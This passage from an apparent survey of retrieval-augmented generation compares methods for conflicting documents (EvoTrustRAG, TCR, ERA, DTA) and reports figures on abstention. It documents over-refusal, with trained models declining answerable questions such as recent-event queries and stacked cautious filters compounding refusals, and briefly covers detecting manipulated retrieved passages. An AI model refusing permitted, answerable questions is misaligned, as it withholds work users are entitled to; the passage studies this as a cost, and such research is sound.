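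*EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tries to identify why documents disagree. Suppose a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg. The system treats this as an update only if the text shows which recommendation came first and gives a specific event that explains the change, such as a revision. It then keeps both doses and marks the older one as historical. If one side looks like manipulation, the system sets it aside, and if neither explanation fits, it labels the conflict unresolved. A final check rejects any answer that gives only one side of an unresolved conflict without mentioning the conflict.

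To detect manipulation, the system hides the disputed claim in each passage and compares the reasons around it. Passages with nearly identical reasons count as weak support, which should help catch paraphrased copies. This comparison could also make an ordinary news agency story look suspicious if many newspapers reprinted it.

The table compares the system with ordinary RAG and two competing systems, all using Qwen 2.5 7B. The middle column covers only the questions each system answered.

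| System | Average accuracy | Answers with an unsupported claim | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 18.6% | 100% |
| TruthfulRAG | 77.9% | 8.4% | 90.7% |
| FaithfulRAG | 80.2% | 9.6% | 89.8% |
| EvoTrustRAG | 81.4% | 7.1% | 82.7% |

EvoTrustRAG had the fewest unsupported claims, but the share of questions it answered was 8 points lower than TruthfulRAG's. The questions it declined were presumably harder than average, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be more faithful on the same questions. Its advantage is clearer on questions about the past, where it scored 79.1% against 74.0% for the best rival. Without the option to leave a conflict unresolved, the system wrongly removed evidence for 12.1% of questions, up from 5.9%. Nie and colleagues note that the system can't recover the truth if every retrieved passage contains the same false claim.

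Ye and colleagues give the generator numerical signals instead of an explanation. Their system, TCR, estimates whether a passage is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer from parametric knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, adding distracting passages lowered accuracy by 7.2 points with TCR and by 18.4 points with a prompt alone. But TCR mainly addresses conflicts between a document and parametric knowledge, so these results are little evidence of how well it handles two documents that contradict each other.

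### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the generator to recognize when to decline. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) sort training questions by whether the model can answer them without documents and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. They then train the model to prefer one response over another for each question.

ERA trains the model to prefer "I don't know" only when neither the model nor the passages have the answer. In that case, it penalizes even a correct answer, because it would be a lucky guess. If the model can answer but the passages don't contain the answer, the preferred response is the correct answer. ERA therefore rewards some answers that are correct but not faithful to the documents, which may suit a general chatbot better than a legal search tool.

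The training also puts more weight on questions where the model's own knowledge and the passages seem to conflict. The table compares ERA with DTA, an earlier method that trains models to abstain, on three sets of questions.

| Model and training | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: declined | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, DTA | 43.6% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
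| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 62.2% | 40.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 49.0% | 59.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7% | 75.9% | 50.6% |

ERA has the better balance overall, but many errors remain. About half of Llama's refusals were on questions it should have answered. Qwen refused answerable questions less often but tried to answer most of the unanswerable ones.

With one version of a simple confidence threshold, Qwen declined 99% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 1.4% of the answerable ones.

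Training can also teach a model to refuse questions it should answer. DTA declined far too often on questions about events from 2010 to 2025, which Shin and colleagues took from Wikipedia's yearly pages. They suspect that the model had memorized refusal patterns from its training data. ERA's F1 score for answers on this set was about twice DTA's.

### Matching the remedy to the documents

The table below follows from how the methods work, since few experiments have compared them on each relation separately.

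| How the documents are related | Remedy that suits them | Remedy likely to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one report | Trace and merge them | Scoring sources by agreement |
| Independent reports, a few of them false | A vote weighted by reliability | Presenting every difference as a debate |
| Older and newer figures | Dating each claim | A vote, since the old figure may be more common |
| Parts of one answer | One model reading everything together | Separate reading with a vote |
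| Different people with one name | One agent per document and an aggregator | A vote with one winner |
| A genuine dispute | Naming each side and its source | Removing the smaller side |
| No document has the answer | Abstention | Falling back on parametric knowledge, if answers must be faithful |

Developers have to apply these remedies in the right order, because some can prevent others from working. If ReliabilityRAG removes the harbour board's report, a later conflict detector finds only documents that agree on March 2011 and lets the generator answer directly. Conflict detection therefore has to come before any step that discards one side of a conflict. Merging copies has to come even earlier, because copies distort both votes and uncertainty scores.

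Merging similar reports can also throw away real support when the reports are not copies. Fine-tuning a model to ignore repetition carries the same risk. Steering a model away from the first passage avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on how similar the passages are.

Combining cautious remedies also increases the share of answerable questions that a system refuses. Suppose a conflict detector blocks 5% of answerable questions, and a generator trained to abstain declines 10% of the rest. Together they refuse 14.5% of answerable questions.
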